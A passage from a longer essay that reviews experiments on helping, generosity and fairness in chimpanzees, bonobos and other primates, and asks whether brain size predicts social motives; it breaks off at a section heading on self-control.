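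The researchers then gave similar tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker in the man's place. All three reliably fetched things she was reaching for, doing so in 24 of 39 trials combined, compared with 3 of 39 in the control. They didn't reliably help with closed doors, botched stacking or other problems, even when the researchers made the problem more obvious and allowed more time. Warneken and Tomasello suspected that the chimpanzees were willing to help but didn't understand her goal in these tasks, since an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually easy to see.

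A caretaker who feeds an animal every day is also a special case, so Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested more chimpanzees with a person they didn't know. These chimpanzees helped without any reward, as infants did. Chimpanzees also helped unrelated chimpanzees get at food.

Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, doubt that this was really help. They point out that the chimpanzees had earlier received occasional rewards for handing things to people, and that occasional rewards can make a habit last. In their own experiment, six chimpanzees could release a wooden peg to unlock a box, which let another chimpanzee shake food out of it. For seven others, releasing the peg locked the box. If the chimpanzees wanted to help, the first group should have released the peg more often than the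 second. At first both groups released it at similarly high rates, 83% and 86%, and both soon lost interest. The peg itself seems to have attracted them, perhaps because the other chimpanzee was making a noise with the box.

That result alone doesn't show indifference, because the chimpanzees apparently hadn't worked out what the peg did. When the researchers let them go to the box themselves, those in the second group still released the peg 61% of the time, which locked them out. After the researchers trained both groups, animals in the first group released the peg 96% of the time when they could get the food themselves, and those in the second never did. When the trained animals were put back with a partner, both groups seldom touched the peg. Those in the first group therefore rarely fed the partner, even though they now knew how.

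This is some of the best evidence of real indifference, though it comes from 11 animals that had already spent many trials releasing a peg without reward. It may also matter whether anyone asks for help. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes a similar experiment in which chimpanzees released more food when a partner was present and requesting it. Tennie and colleagues count that as giving in to begging. People often give to charity for the same reason, so I would hesitate to exclude such giving.

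### Choosing to feed a partner

Experiments can make generosity easier by letting an animal feed another without giving up any food itself. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let chimpanzees use a rope or a hose to choose between two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but one also delivered an identical portion to the neighboring enclosure. The researchers compared choices when a familiar chimpanzee was in that enclosure with choices when it was empty. A chooser with even a slight wish to feed its neighbor should have picked the generous option more often when a neighbor was there.

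None of the 18 chimpanzees chose the generous option significantly more often when another chimpanzee would benefit. In Louisiana, whether the generous option was on the left or the right affected their choices much more than whether another chimpanzee would benefit. When only one option fed the chimpanzees in Texas, they picked it more than 90% of the time, so they weren't choosing carelessly.

De Waal thought the equipment had hidden the animals' generosity. He and Victoria Horner replaced it with colored tokens, as National Geographic's *Charity of the apes* reports. Two chimpanzees sat close together with a mesh between them. One picked a token from a bucket and handed it to the experimenter, who fed either that chimpanzee alone or both, depending on the token's color.

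| Chimpanzees | Generous choices with no partner | Generous choices with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Silk and colleagues, Louisiana | 56% | 58% |
| Silk and colleagues, Texas | 48% | 48% |
| Horner and de Waal | 46% | 59% |

The last row shows a difference of 13 percentage points, or about one extra generous choice in eight. Horner called the preference overwhelming, which overstates it. Still, Silk and colleagues calculated that they would very probably have detected an effect of about this size, so small samples are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

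Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that Horner's results were uninterpretable, because her team ran the sessions without a partner last, when the chimpanzees might have grown tired of the generous token. Tennie and colleagues suggest the chimpanzees had learned to like the sound of the experimenter unwrapping food. Later work hasn't settled the matter. Mendonça, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, found some generosity with different equipment. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* (2014), chimpanzees were weakly generous in one version of the task and not in the others.

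Human children don't always pass this kind of test either. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a 2023 review critical of Tomasello's views, describes a study that gave a version of it to chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, children and adults. Five-year-olds showed no preference for the generous option. Seven-year-olds chose it only when they got the better food, and chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. Only the adults were generous regardless of which food they got themselves. It would be wrong to conclude from this that five-year-olds are indifferent to other people, so failing the same task is weak evidence of indifference in chimpanzees.

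### The ultimatum game

Fairness is harder to test than kindness, because it includes being willing to give something up when another person is unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. In most Western studies, people offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below 20%.

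In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) adapted the game for 11 chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays of ten raisins and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or refuse by leaving it for a minute, after which the experimenter took everything away. One tray always gave eight raisins to the proposer and two to the responder, while the split on the other tray varied. When the other tray offered five each, proposers still chose the unequal tray 75% of the time, and responders refused only 5% of those unequal offers. Adult humans in the same game refuse an eight-two split most often when the proposer could have split the money equally, but the chimpanzees' refusals showed no such pattern.

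With those responders, a proposer could expect about 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 raisins from the unequal tray and 5 from the equal one. But the title's claim that chimpanzees are rational maximizers fits less well when the other tray gave all ten raisins to the proposer. Responders accepted 56% of those offers, even though they got nothing, so the ten-zero tray was worth about 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 raisins to the proposer, while the eight-two tray was worth 8 × 0.86 = 6.9. Proposers still chose the ten-zero tray almost half the time.

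Some of those responders probably pulled because they couldn't stop themselves. In a separate check, the chimpanzees held back only about 64% of the time when pulling would bring them no food. Refusing by sitting still may be an odd way for humans to express anger too. *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which people who had to wait a minute to refuse an offer accepted most offers, as the chimpanzees had.

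Proctor and colleagues used tokens instead. One token earned the proposer and the partner three pieces of banana each, and the other earned the proposer five and the partner one. The proposer passed a token through the mesh to the partner, who could return it to the experimenter for the food or keep it. All four proposers chose the equal token more often than in an earlier test where the partner had no say. Their rates rose from 13% to 58%, from 0% to 71%, from 17% to 67% and from 14% to 92%.

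The change is striking, but a wish for fairness is only one explanation. A proposer who cares only about bananas should also prefer the equal token if it expects the partner to refuse the selfish one often enough. If the partner always accepts three each and refuses five-one with probability p, the equal token pays better when

3 > 5 × (1 − p), or p > 40%.

No partner ever refused anything, so nothing the proposers experienced in the game justified such a fear. Some partners did make threats, though, including one that spat water at the proposer and hit the mesh. Another possibility is that passing tokens through a partner disrupted what the proposers had learned, which would push their choices toward 50%. The choices of two of the four proposers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. A rate of 71% is presumably 17 choices out of 24, and a coin would produce a result at least that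 lopsided about 6% of the time. Only the animal at 92% clearly preferred the equal split.

More recent experiments have given responders some bargaining power. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), the responder sometimes had another source of food. Proposers then tended to make fairer offers, and responders used the alternative to reject unequal ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two proposers competed for one responder, and chimpanzees raised their offers over the trials. These results make apes look much better at bargaining than the 2007 study did. They are weaker evidence that apes dislike unfairness, because a proposer interested only in its own food would also have reason to offer more when the responder has alternatives.

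### The case for continuity

De Waal argued more broadly that evolution modifies what already exists, so biologists should expect human kindness to have precursors in other apes. He accused researchers of treating a failure to find generosity as proof of its absence, and thought journals encouraged this because readers like to hear that humans are special. His complaint has some merit, since helping a stranger without reward seemed uniquely human until Warneken and colleagues tested chimpanzees and found that they did it too.

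Observers have also seen chimpanzees do things that the experiments would not predict, such as consoling the losers of fights and adopting unrelated orphans. Proctor and colleagues describe an adolescent female who broke up a quarrel between two juveniles over a leafy branch by snapping it in two and giving half to each. Such stories show that chimpanzees sometimes do these things, but seldom show why. Tennie and colleagues note that animals that console others suffer less of the aggression that victims take out on bystanders, so a consoler may also be protecting itself.

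Other evidence for a sense of fairness in animals comes from experiments in which capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees refused a reward after seeing a partner get a better one. Tomasello replies that six laboratories failed to reproduce the monkey result with stricter controls, and three studies from one laboratory failed to reproduce the chimpanzee result. An animal may refuse a lesser reward because it was hoping for the better one, whether or not another animal got it.

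The results tend to match the views of the researchers who got them. De Waal's group found generosity and fairness, and Tomasello's group found mostly self-interest. But Tomasello also coauthored both papers in which chimpanzees helped people, and Sarah Brosnan coauthored both Silk and colleagues' negative study and Proctor and colleagues' positive one. Brosnan noted that capuchins could be generous when using the kind of levers and trays that supposedly confuse chimpanzees. If so, complicated equipment can't be the whole reason chimpanzees did badly.

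### Upbringing and inheritance

Children and captive apes grow up in very different conditions, so a difference in behavior between them may not be inborn. Children are encouraged to share almost as soon as they can hold a toy. The chimpanzees in these studies lived in zoos, sanctuaries and laboratories, and some had lost their mothers early. Warneken and Tomasello thought that growing up with humans might have made their three chimpanzees more cooperative.

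Some social motives seem to survive large differences in rearing. Mulholland, Neal Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Are conspecific social videos rewarding to chimpanzees?*, gave 85 chimpanzees a screen that played a short video whenever they touched it. They touched it more for videos of other chimpanzees than for videos of vehicles, people or other animals. The 60 chimpanzees reared by their mothers and the 25 reared in a nursery did not differ significantly. Watching their own kind therefore seems to be rewarding in itself for chimpanzees, as it is for people.

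A more direct test is to raise an ape as a child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee seven and a half months old, and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. They dressed her, fed her at the table and treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to respond to spoken requests, at first better than Donald did, and became deeply attached to Winthrop. But she never learned to speak, and she went on climbing, biting and giving the barks that chimpanzees make over food, which Donald began to imitate. Other families later kept chimpanzees for longer, and those animals also still behaved like chimpanzees, often becoming too strong and unpredictable to live with.

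Studies of home-raised apes make it unlikely that upbringing alone explains the gap. They can't identify which inherited difference matters, because Gua inherited a chimpanzee's brain size along with its circuits and chemistry. They also provide little evidence about the finer motives in Tomasello's scheme, since nobody tested whether Gua cared about her reputation and she spent only nine months in a human home.

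Comparisons among human societies show how much upbringing can affect behavior within one species. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) reported results from economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and have to divide the catch, offered 58% on average. The Hadza of Tanzania share food every day, partly because they fear exclusion if they don't, but in the game they made some of the lowest offers and often refused each other's offers. In parts of New Guinea, people turned down offers of more than half, apparently because a large gift creates an unwelcome debt.

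The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made low offers in the ultimatum game and accepted nearly all of them. Their results resemble those of Jensen and colleagues' chimpanzees, but this doesn't show that the two species share an attitude to fairness, because the Machiguenga have language, obligations to kin and rules about sharing that the game didn't measure. As far as anyone knows, their brains don't differ from those of the Lamalera in any way that would explain why the two groups played differently. Behavior in one game can therefore vary greatly without any difference in brain size, and perhaps without much difference in innate drives.

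*The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, notes that people in different cultures disagree about what counts as a fair offer and whether to punish an unfair one. But all of these societies have some notion of what people owe each other, and according to Tomasello, people in every human society share food far more than other great apes do. When and with whom people share seems to depend a good deal on culture, but the readiness to learn such rules may be universal.

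### How large the gap is

The two camps disagree less about behavior than the titles of their papers suggest. Tomasello told The New York Times that chimpanzees help when it requires little sacrifice but don't give up their own food for others. John Mitani, who studies wild chimpanzees, accepted Horner's results but told National Geographic that humans stand out because they sometimes go out of their way for total strangers. He doubted that anyone could run her experiment with chimpanzees that didn't know each other, because chimpanzees react so badly to strangers.

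The evidence for a difference between humans and chimpanzees is weakest for help that takes little effort and goes to a familiar individual, and a few better experiments could show that there is no difference. The species differ more reliably in sharing at a sacrifice, concern for rules that don't affect oneself, and cooperation with strangers, because these differences appear in everyday life as well as in the laboratory. People donate blood to strangers, for example, and chimpanzees have no known equivalent, however the disputed experiments turn out.

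Nearly all of the difference between human and ape motives concerns how individuals treat each other. There is little sign that humans and apes differ as deeply over food, warmth, pain or fear. An explanation based on brain size would have to account for this unevenness, because if brain growth had altered motives in general, people and chimpanzees should differ over much more than sharing.

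## Chimpanzees and bonobos: different temperaments at similar brain size

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ mainly in how they treat each other, as humans and apes do, but their brains are nearly the same size. The two species look so alike that zoologists treated them as one until about 1933. They do differ in temperament, though recent fieldwork has corrected part of the popular picture, in which chimpanzees are violent and ruled by males while bonobos are peaceful and ruled by females.

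### A recent split and a small difference in size

The Congo River separates the two species, chimpanzees to the north and bonobos to the south. *The mitochondrial ancestor of bonobos and the origin of their major haplogroups* lists a whole-genome estimate of 1.74 million years ago for their split, with a range of 1.54 to 1.96 million. *Analysis of Chimpanzee History Based on Genome Sequence Alignments* (Caswell, Mallick and colleagues, 2008) puts the split later, at about 1.29 million years ago. Even a high estimate of 2.1 million years is only about a third of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, so chimpanzees and bonobos have had much less time to accumulate other differences than humans and chimpanzees have.

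*Human Social Evolution* gives average brain volumes of 346 cubic centimeters for bonobos, 375 for chimpanzees and 1,240 for humans. The bonobo average is 8% below the chimpanzee average, while the human average is 3.3 times the chimpanzee average. Getting from a chimpanzee brain to a human one would take nearly 15 successive increases, each proportional to the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees. If both apes follow the primate scaling rule, bonobos have only 7% or 8% fewer neurons than chimpanzees.

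Chimpanzees differ from each other by much more than that. The space inside their skulls ranges from 307 to 461 milliliters, according to *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*, and the average bonobo brain is well within that range. The averages also depend on the sample and on whether researchers measured the brain or the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* uses a chimpanzee average of 405 milliliters for the skull, but the gap between that and the bonobo brain figure is still only 15%.

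Brain size has changed a little since chimpanzees and bonobos split. *Evolutionary divergence of neuroanatomical organization and related genes in chimpanzees and bonobos* (Staes, Smaers and colleagues, 2018) estimated what their common ancestor's brain was like from measurements of living apes and humans, including brain volumes for 58 bonobos and 363 chimpanzees. Bonobo brains seem to have shrunk since the split, especially in males, while chimpanzee brains grew.

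### Cooperation, strangers and risk

Hare and colleagues (2007) gave pairs of apes food that they could reach only by pulling together. Bonobos did better than chimpanzees when one partner could easily take all the food, which the researchers attributed to bonobos' greater tolerance. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* repeated the comparison with other groups. Again, the two species cooperated about equally well when the food was easy to share, and bonobos cooperated better when one animal could monopolize it. But these bonobos and chimpanzees scored about the same on tolerance, so tolerance may not explain the difference.

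A difference in ability could partly explain why the two species cooperate differently. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that bonobos were better at problems that involve understanding others, and chimpanzees at problems that involve tools and physical causes. A bonobo that understands its partner better may cooperate more without caring more about the partner.

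Behavior toward strangers is better evidence of a difference in motive, since chimpanzees react so badly to them. Tan and Hare (2013), in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, ran four experiments testing whether bonobos would share food with strangers. The bonobos gave up some of their own food when this let them interact with a stranger, but not when interaction was impossible. They did help a stranger get food that was out of reach even without any interaction, so a wish for company can't explain all of their generosity.

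In later experiments, Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that bonobos helped an unfamiliar bonobo get food even when it hadn't asked. Neither paper tested chimpanzees on the same tasks, and Staes and colleagues note that studies comparing the two species' generosity disagree. Still, bonobos seem interested in meeting strangers, and chimpanzees mostly don't. The bonobos' helping also makes kindness to strangers less distinctively human, though no bonobo is known to sacrifice as much for strangers as humans do.

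The species also differ in their willingness to gamble. Heilbronner and colleagues (2008) offered apes a choice between a fixed amount of food and a gamble that yielded the same amount on average. Chimpanzees tended to choose the gamble, while bonobos tended to choose the fixed amount. Haun, Nawroth and Call (2011), in *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, tested all four nonhuman great apes and varied the chance of winning. All four tended to take risks, but chimpanzees and orangutans did so more often than bonobos and gorillas. Bonobos tend to have slightly smaller brains than chimpanzees, and gorillas larger ones. Since both gambled less than chimpanzees, willingness to gamble doesn't rise or fall steadily with brain size among these apes.

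A preference for risk may also depend on the terms of the gamble. *Reduced risk-seeking in chimpanzees in a zero-outcome game* reports that at least some chimpanzees became more cautious when they could end up with nothing. Learning more from wins than from losses can also produce a preference for risk, so this preference is weaker evidence about drives than the interest in strangers.

### Aggression within groups

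In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested the belief that male bonobos are peaceful. They followed individual males in three bonobo communities at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe, in Tanzania, and recorded every aggressive act that involved these males and another adult.

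| | Male bonobos | Male chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts recorded | 521 | 654 |
| Acts per hour (median male) | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Acts with physical contact per hour (median male) | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of acts by the followed male against a female | 3% | 32% |
| Share of acts by a female against the followed male | 16% | 2% |
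| Share of the followed males' own attacks made with male allies | 1% | 13% |

The typical male bonobo was involved in an aggressive act about every 4 hours, and the typical male chimpanzee about every 12. The ratio was similar for physical acts such as hitting and biting. Bonobo males mostly fought each other and rarely attacked females, who often outrank them. In both species, males who made more physical attacks mated more often.

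These results are compatible with the absence of recorded lethal raids by bonobos, because an animal can fight often without fighting to kill. Male chimpanzees band together to attack neighboring groups, and in some populations they also kill infants and adults of their own community. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that this danger may actually make everyday fights less common among chimpanzees. They draw on the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model in which two animals compete for something worth V, and the loser of an all-out fight pays a cost C. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a point where animals choose to fight with probability

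p = V / C.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 points. If a defeat takes away 4 points, animals choose to fight half the time. If it takes away 12, they choose to fight only a sixth of the time, although the prize is worth just as much. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may also face his opponent's allies, and he may alienate males he needs against neighboring groups. Male bonobos seldom form such alliances, so they have less to lose by fighting. How often males fight is therefore a poor measure of how much they want to win.

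The finding is a problem for the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that selection against aggressive males made bonobos gentler, much as breeding made dogs gentler than wolves. Brian Hare, one of its main proponents, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of it need refinement but that the important difference remains: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes proactive aggression, which is planned, from reactive aggression, a quick response to a threat or frustration. Raids are probably proactive, and most fights within a group are probably reactive. Bonobos could have lost much of their proactive aggression while keeping the reactive kind.

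Studies of other groups have found different results. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) cite another comparison in the wild, in which male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, Uganda, showed more physical aggression than male bonobos at Wamba. In their own study of 189 apes in 13 bonobo and nine chimpanzee groups at European zoos, they found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but groups varied widely. Two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobo groups, as were two of the three least aggressive.

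The zoo apes did differ in whom they attacked. Bonobo females were more aggressive toward males than chimpanzee females were, as at Kokolopori. Zoo apes don't have to compete for territory or search for food, so this pattern isn't just a response to conditions in the wild. It may be partly inborn, although young apes could also learn from their elders which sex defers to the other.

### Relations between groups

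Chimpanzee communities are usually hostile when they meet, while bonobo communities often travel together for long periods, groom each other and share food. This difference could arise even if males of both species want the same things. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* points out that female bonobos are sexually receptive for more of their lives than female chimpanzees, which leaves males with less need to take mates from neighboring communities. Food may matter too, since bonobo groups meet more often when fruit is abundant.

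Meetings between bonobo groups aren't always friendly. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack at Kokolopori in August 2024. In a fruiting tree, four females and a male from one community chased and attacked a low-ranking female from another. Fifteen minutes later, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying the victim's 52-day-old infant. Her adolescent brother took it, dropped it and dragged it along the ground. Their mother then carried the infant and held it to her nipples, but it died the next day.

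This is the first documented infant death to follow an attack by another bonobo group. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and an adult female from the attackers' community tried to care for it, so the death seems to have been a by-product of the fight. The case is very different from a chimpanzee raid. But researchers have observed bonobos for far fewer years than chimpanzees, and could have missed rare killings.

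### Differences in emotional circuits

The brains of the two species are alike in most respects. Hopkins, Lyn and Cantalupo (2009), in *Volumetric and Lateralized Differences in Selected Brain Regions*, scanned eight bonobos and eight chimpanzees matched for age, sex and upbringing. After adjusting for brain size, they found that chimpanzees had a larger cerebellum and that the hippocampus and putamen showed borderline differences. These structures are involved more in movement and memory than in temperament.

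The differences in circuits for emotion are more suggestive. Rilling, Scholz and colleagues (2011), in *Differences between chimpanzees and bonobos in neural systems supporting social cognition*, found that bonobos have more gray matter than chimpanzees in two regions that help to register distress, the right dorsal amygdala and the right anterior insula. Bonobos also had a larger pathway between the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The researchers link this pathway to the control of aggressive impulses and a reluctance to harm others. Issa and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Bonobo and Chimpanzee Brain Microstructure Reveals Differences in Socio-emotional Circuits*, found that bonobos have more space between cell bodies in parts of the amygdala and cingulate. Branches, fibers and synapses fill that space, so these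 regions may be more richly connected in bonobos.

The largest reported difference is in the density of the amygdala fibers that deliver serotonin, a neuromodulator that affects how strongly the amygdala responds. In *Differential Serotonergic Innervation of the Amygdala in Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2015), Stimpson and colleagues identified these fibers by the serotonin transporter and found them more than twice as dense in bonobos as in chimpanzees. The difference was greatest in the basal and central nuclei. The central nucleus sends signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem, so extra serotonin there could affect how readily an animal becomes afraid or angry.

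Brain size can't plausibly explain this difference in fiber density. If density followed a power law so steep that a brain 8% smaller had twice the density, the human amygdala would have less than one twenty-thousandth of the chimpanzee's density. Evolution seems to have altered a particular circuit, as with dopamine in the human striatum.

It is less certain that the serotonin fibers cause the difference in temperament. Few bonobo brains are available to study, and the data sets that Staes and colleagues gathered had only two to six bonobos each, except for the data on whole-brain volume. An animal's social life may also affect its brain chemistry. Staes and colleagues looked for a genetic cause in 100 genes linked to autism and related traits, but found no clear difference between the species in how fast the proteins made by those genes had evolved. The relevant changes may be in other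 genes, or in the DNA that controls when genes are active.

### Implications for the argument from apes

Chimpanzees have slightly larger brains than bonobos but are much less tolerant of strangers. This is only weak evidence against the idea that larger brains make apes more tolerant, because the difference in size is small enough that other causes could easily have outweighed its effect. It is much better evidence that motives can diverge without much brain growth. Foxes that Russian researchers bred for tameness are another example. According to *Human Social Evolution*, their brains are about as large as those of unselected foxes.

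Bonobos also make it harder to say what the common ancestor of humans and apes was like. Staes and colleagues conclude that neither bonobos nor chimpanzees have kept the brain anatomy of their own common ancestor, and the same may be true of temperament. People and chimpanzees may therefore differ partly because chimpanzees became more hostile.

The earlier Bayesian calculation assumed a 90% chance that human and ape motives would differ even if enlargement alone couldn't change them. The bonobo comparison makes that figure more believable. Suppose that two ape lineages have only an even chance of developing different motives in 1.7 million years, for reasons unrelated to size. The human and chimpanzee lineages have been apart for about 3.8 times as long, so if the chance stays the same throughout, the probability of a gap is

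1 − 0.5^3.8 ≈ 93%.

One pair of species is far too little evidence to establish an even chance of such a difference, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees may be of a larger kind. But if a difference was this likely even without enlargement, finding one is only weak evidence that enlargement changes motives.

None of this shows that enlargement is harmless. Chimpanzees and bonobos have brains of nearly the same size, so their different temperaments show that temperament has causes other than brain size, but not whether a threefold enlargement changes motives. Neither species has undergone such an enlargement since they split, so they would probably differ whether or not it changes motives.

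## What brain size predicts across many species

A single pair of species, such as bonobos and chimpanzees, differs in too many ways for researchers to tell what causes a difference in temperament. Comparing many species helps because their traits do not all change together. Orangutans and chimpanzees both have large brains, for example, but orangutans live mostly alone and chimpanzees live in communities. If brain size shaped motives, a trend should appear across many species despite their other differences. In 2014, two research teams published large comparisons, one of helping and one of self-control. Brain size predicted self-control fairly well but predicted helping poorly.

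### Relatives as data points

A large sample of related species can contain less evidence than it seems to. Suppose that five species of marmoset all have small brains and all feed their companions. They may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case the traits came together once, not five times. If shared ancestry makes the values for any two species correlate at r, then for estimating an average, n species are worth only

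n / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

independent ones. With r at 0.75, the five marmosets are worth 5/4, or 1.25 species.

Phylogenetic regression accounts for shared ancestry when fitting a line. Ordinary regression treats each species' deviation from the line as independent. Phylogenetic regression instead assumes that species sharing most of their history tend to deviate in the same direction, and it gives less weight to the deviations they share. Researchers usually estimate the strength of this correlation from the data, as a number called λ. A λ of 0 means that relatives are no more alike than other species once the line has been fitted, while a λ of 1 means that they are as alike as expected if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree.

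The correction cannot identify the cause of a trait that evolved only once. Anything else that evolved on the same branch is an equally good candidate, no matter how many descendant species researchers test.

### A test of unprompted helping

For *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Burkart, Allon and colleagues gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species. The species were two lemurs, nine monkeys, two gibbons, chimpanzees, and humans, represented by kindergarten children in Zurich. The researchers wanted to measure help that nobody had asked for, whereas in many helping experiments with chimpanzees and children, someone was visibly reaching for something.

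The researchers placed a board with a food bowl outside the cage. An animal could pull the board close by its handle. The board slid back when the animal let go, and the bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal that pulled could never get the food, but a companion could. Each animal had first learned to pull the board for itself, with the bowl next to the handle.

The researchers then ran five sessions with food in the bowl and five without, each with 70 trials. A group's score was the percentage of trials in which an animal received food during the last two food sessions. The score counted only animals that pulled significantly more when there was food to deliver, which excluded those that pulled just because they liked the handle. In groups that kept giving, the researchers later blocked access to the bowl to check whether the animals would lose interest in pulling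 when no one could get the food.

The species differed widely in how often they delivered food. Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, did so in 98.6% of trials in their last session, while lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two sessions. Japanese macaques delivered seven pieces in 140 trials, six of them involving the dominant female's young daughter.

Burkart and colleagues compared several explanations for these differences. They used brain size to test the idea that helping requires intelligence. They measured tolerance by how evenly group members shared food that anyone could take. They also scored allomaternal care, which is the care infants receive from anyone other than the mother. The table shows how far each predictor's AICc is from that of the best predictor. AICc measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. A larger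 gap means a worse predictor.

| Predictor of helping | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds among females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds among males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A gap of Δ makes the worse model e^(−Δ/2) times as well supported as the better one. For brain size without humans, the worse model has about 1/21,000 of the better one's support. This figure overstates the difference, because it depends on the model's assumptions being correct and there are only 15 species, but allomaternal care is still clearly the better-supported predictor.

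Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains helped slightly less. This is probably because marmosets and tamarins have small brains and share infant care, and the effect of brain size vanished in models that included allomaternal care. Adding humans, who have large brains and help a lot, cancelled the downward trend and left brain size about as poor a predictor as the worst in the table. The children were less than one standard deviation from the line fitted to the other primates, so one could have predicted their helping fairly well from how much help human mothers get, without knowing anything about human brains.

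### How shared infant care could produce a motive

Burkart and colleagues propose that shared care works only if the helpers look for chances to help. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, marmosets do this by holding out food, calling the infants and waiting for them to take it. In a species whose infants depend on such helpers, natural selection would favor animals that find feeding others rewarding, and the motive might then extend to companions of any age.

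Human ancestors may have gone through something similar. Burkart and colleagues suggest that they moved into savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* argues that apes with children as slow-growing as ours could not have evolved unless mothers had help feeding them. On this account, shared care added a motive to an already clever ape, and chimpanzees lack that motive because their mothers raise young largely alone.

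This is a version of the explanation that evolution changed the motivational circuits separately from brain size. It could also explain why generosity and large brains occur together in humans even if neither produced the other. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* says shared care was a likely early trigger for a set of human traits, including larger brains, but that the traits probably reinforced each other and their order is hard to establish. But the experiment did not test whether the motive is innate. Marmosets grow up surrounded by helpers, so they might partly learn to help.

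### Objections to the infant-care explanation

In *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) doubt that the test measures anything that matters in nature. Wild marmosets and tamarins give food almost entirely to the young, usually by tolerating theft after the young beg, and they often resist. Adults rarely give food to other adults, though such giving is much of what the experiment rewarded. Thornton and colleagues also object that allomaternal care includes care by fathers, which is common in species without other helpers. They see no reason why help with infants should lead to larger brains in particular, since a mother with energy to spare could have more babies instead, as marmosets and tamarins do.

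There are also few independent cases. Humans and the family of marmosets and tamarins are the only primates in which individuals other than the parents extensively help feed the young. Burkart and colleagues estimated λ at or near 0 in most of their analyses, but 15 species are too few to estimate it well. Marmosets and tamarins also share other unusual traits, such as small bodies and frequent twins, which the regression can't easily separate from shared care.

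*Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) raises another worry, that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group. Groups of the same species can differ a lot. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the test for 72 birds of the crow family in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). The birds delivered food to others by landing on a perch. One group of three New Caledonian crows delivered food in 70% of trials, while a pair of the same species delivered none.

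The bird experiment still gives the infant-care explanation some independent support. The two species in which birds other than the parents help at the nest, azure-winged magpies and carrion crows, delivered food in 57% to 98% of trials. Groups of the other species delivered it in 0% to 33% of trials, except for the generous New Caledonian crows. The effect of shared care appeared mainly in females, while males helped more if their species nested in colonies. The result was somewhat fragile because the experiment included only eight species, and the model was no longer reliable when the researchers left out the jackdaws.

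In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) tested 13 bonobos and found no generosity. That fits the infant-care explanation, because bonobo mothers do not rely on helpers. But bonobos did help strangers get food in Tan and Hare's experiments, so the group test evidently measures one kind of helping and misses others.

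These objections weaken the claim that shared care causes helping more than they weaken the finding about brain size. Better sampling might show that tolerance or pair bonds matter more than infant care. But some of the most helpful animals in the sample had some of the smallest brains, so it would take a much larger error to hide a strong tendency for larger-brained primates to be more helpful. There could still be a weak effect, or one that appears only in brains larger than a chimpanzee's.

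### Self-control and brain volume

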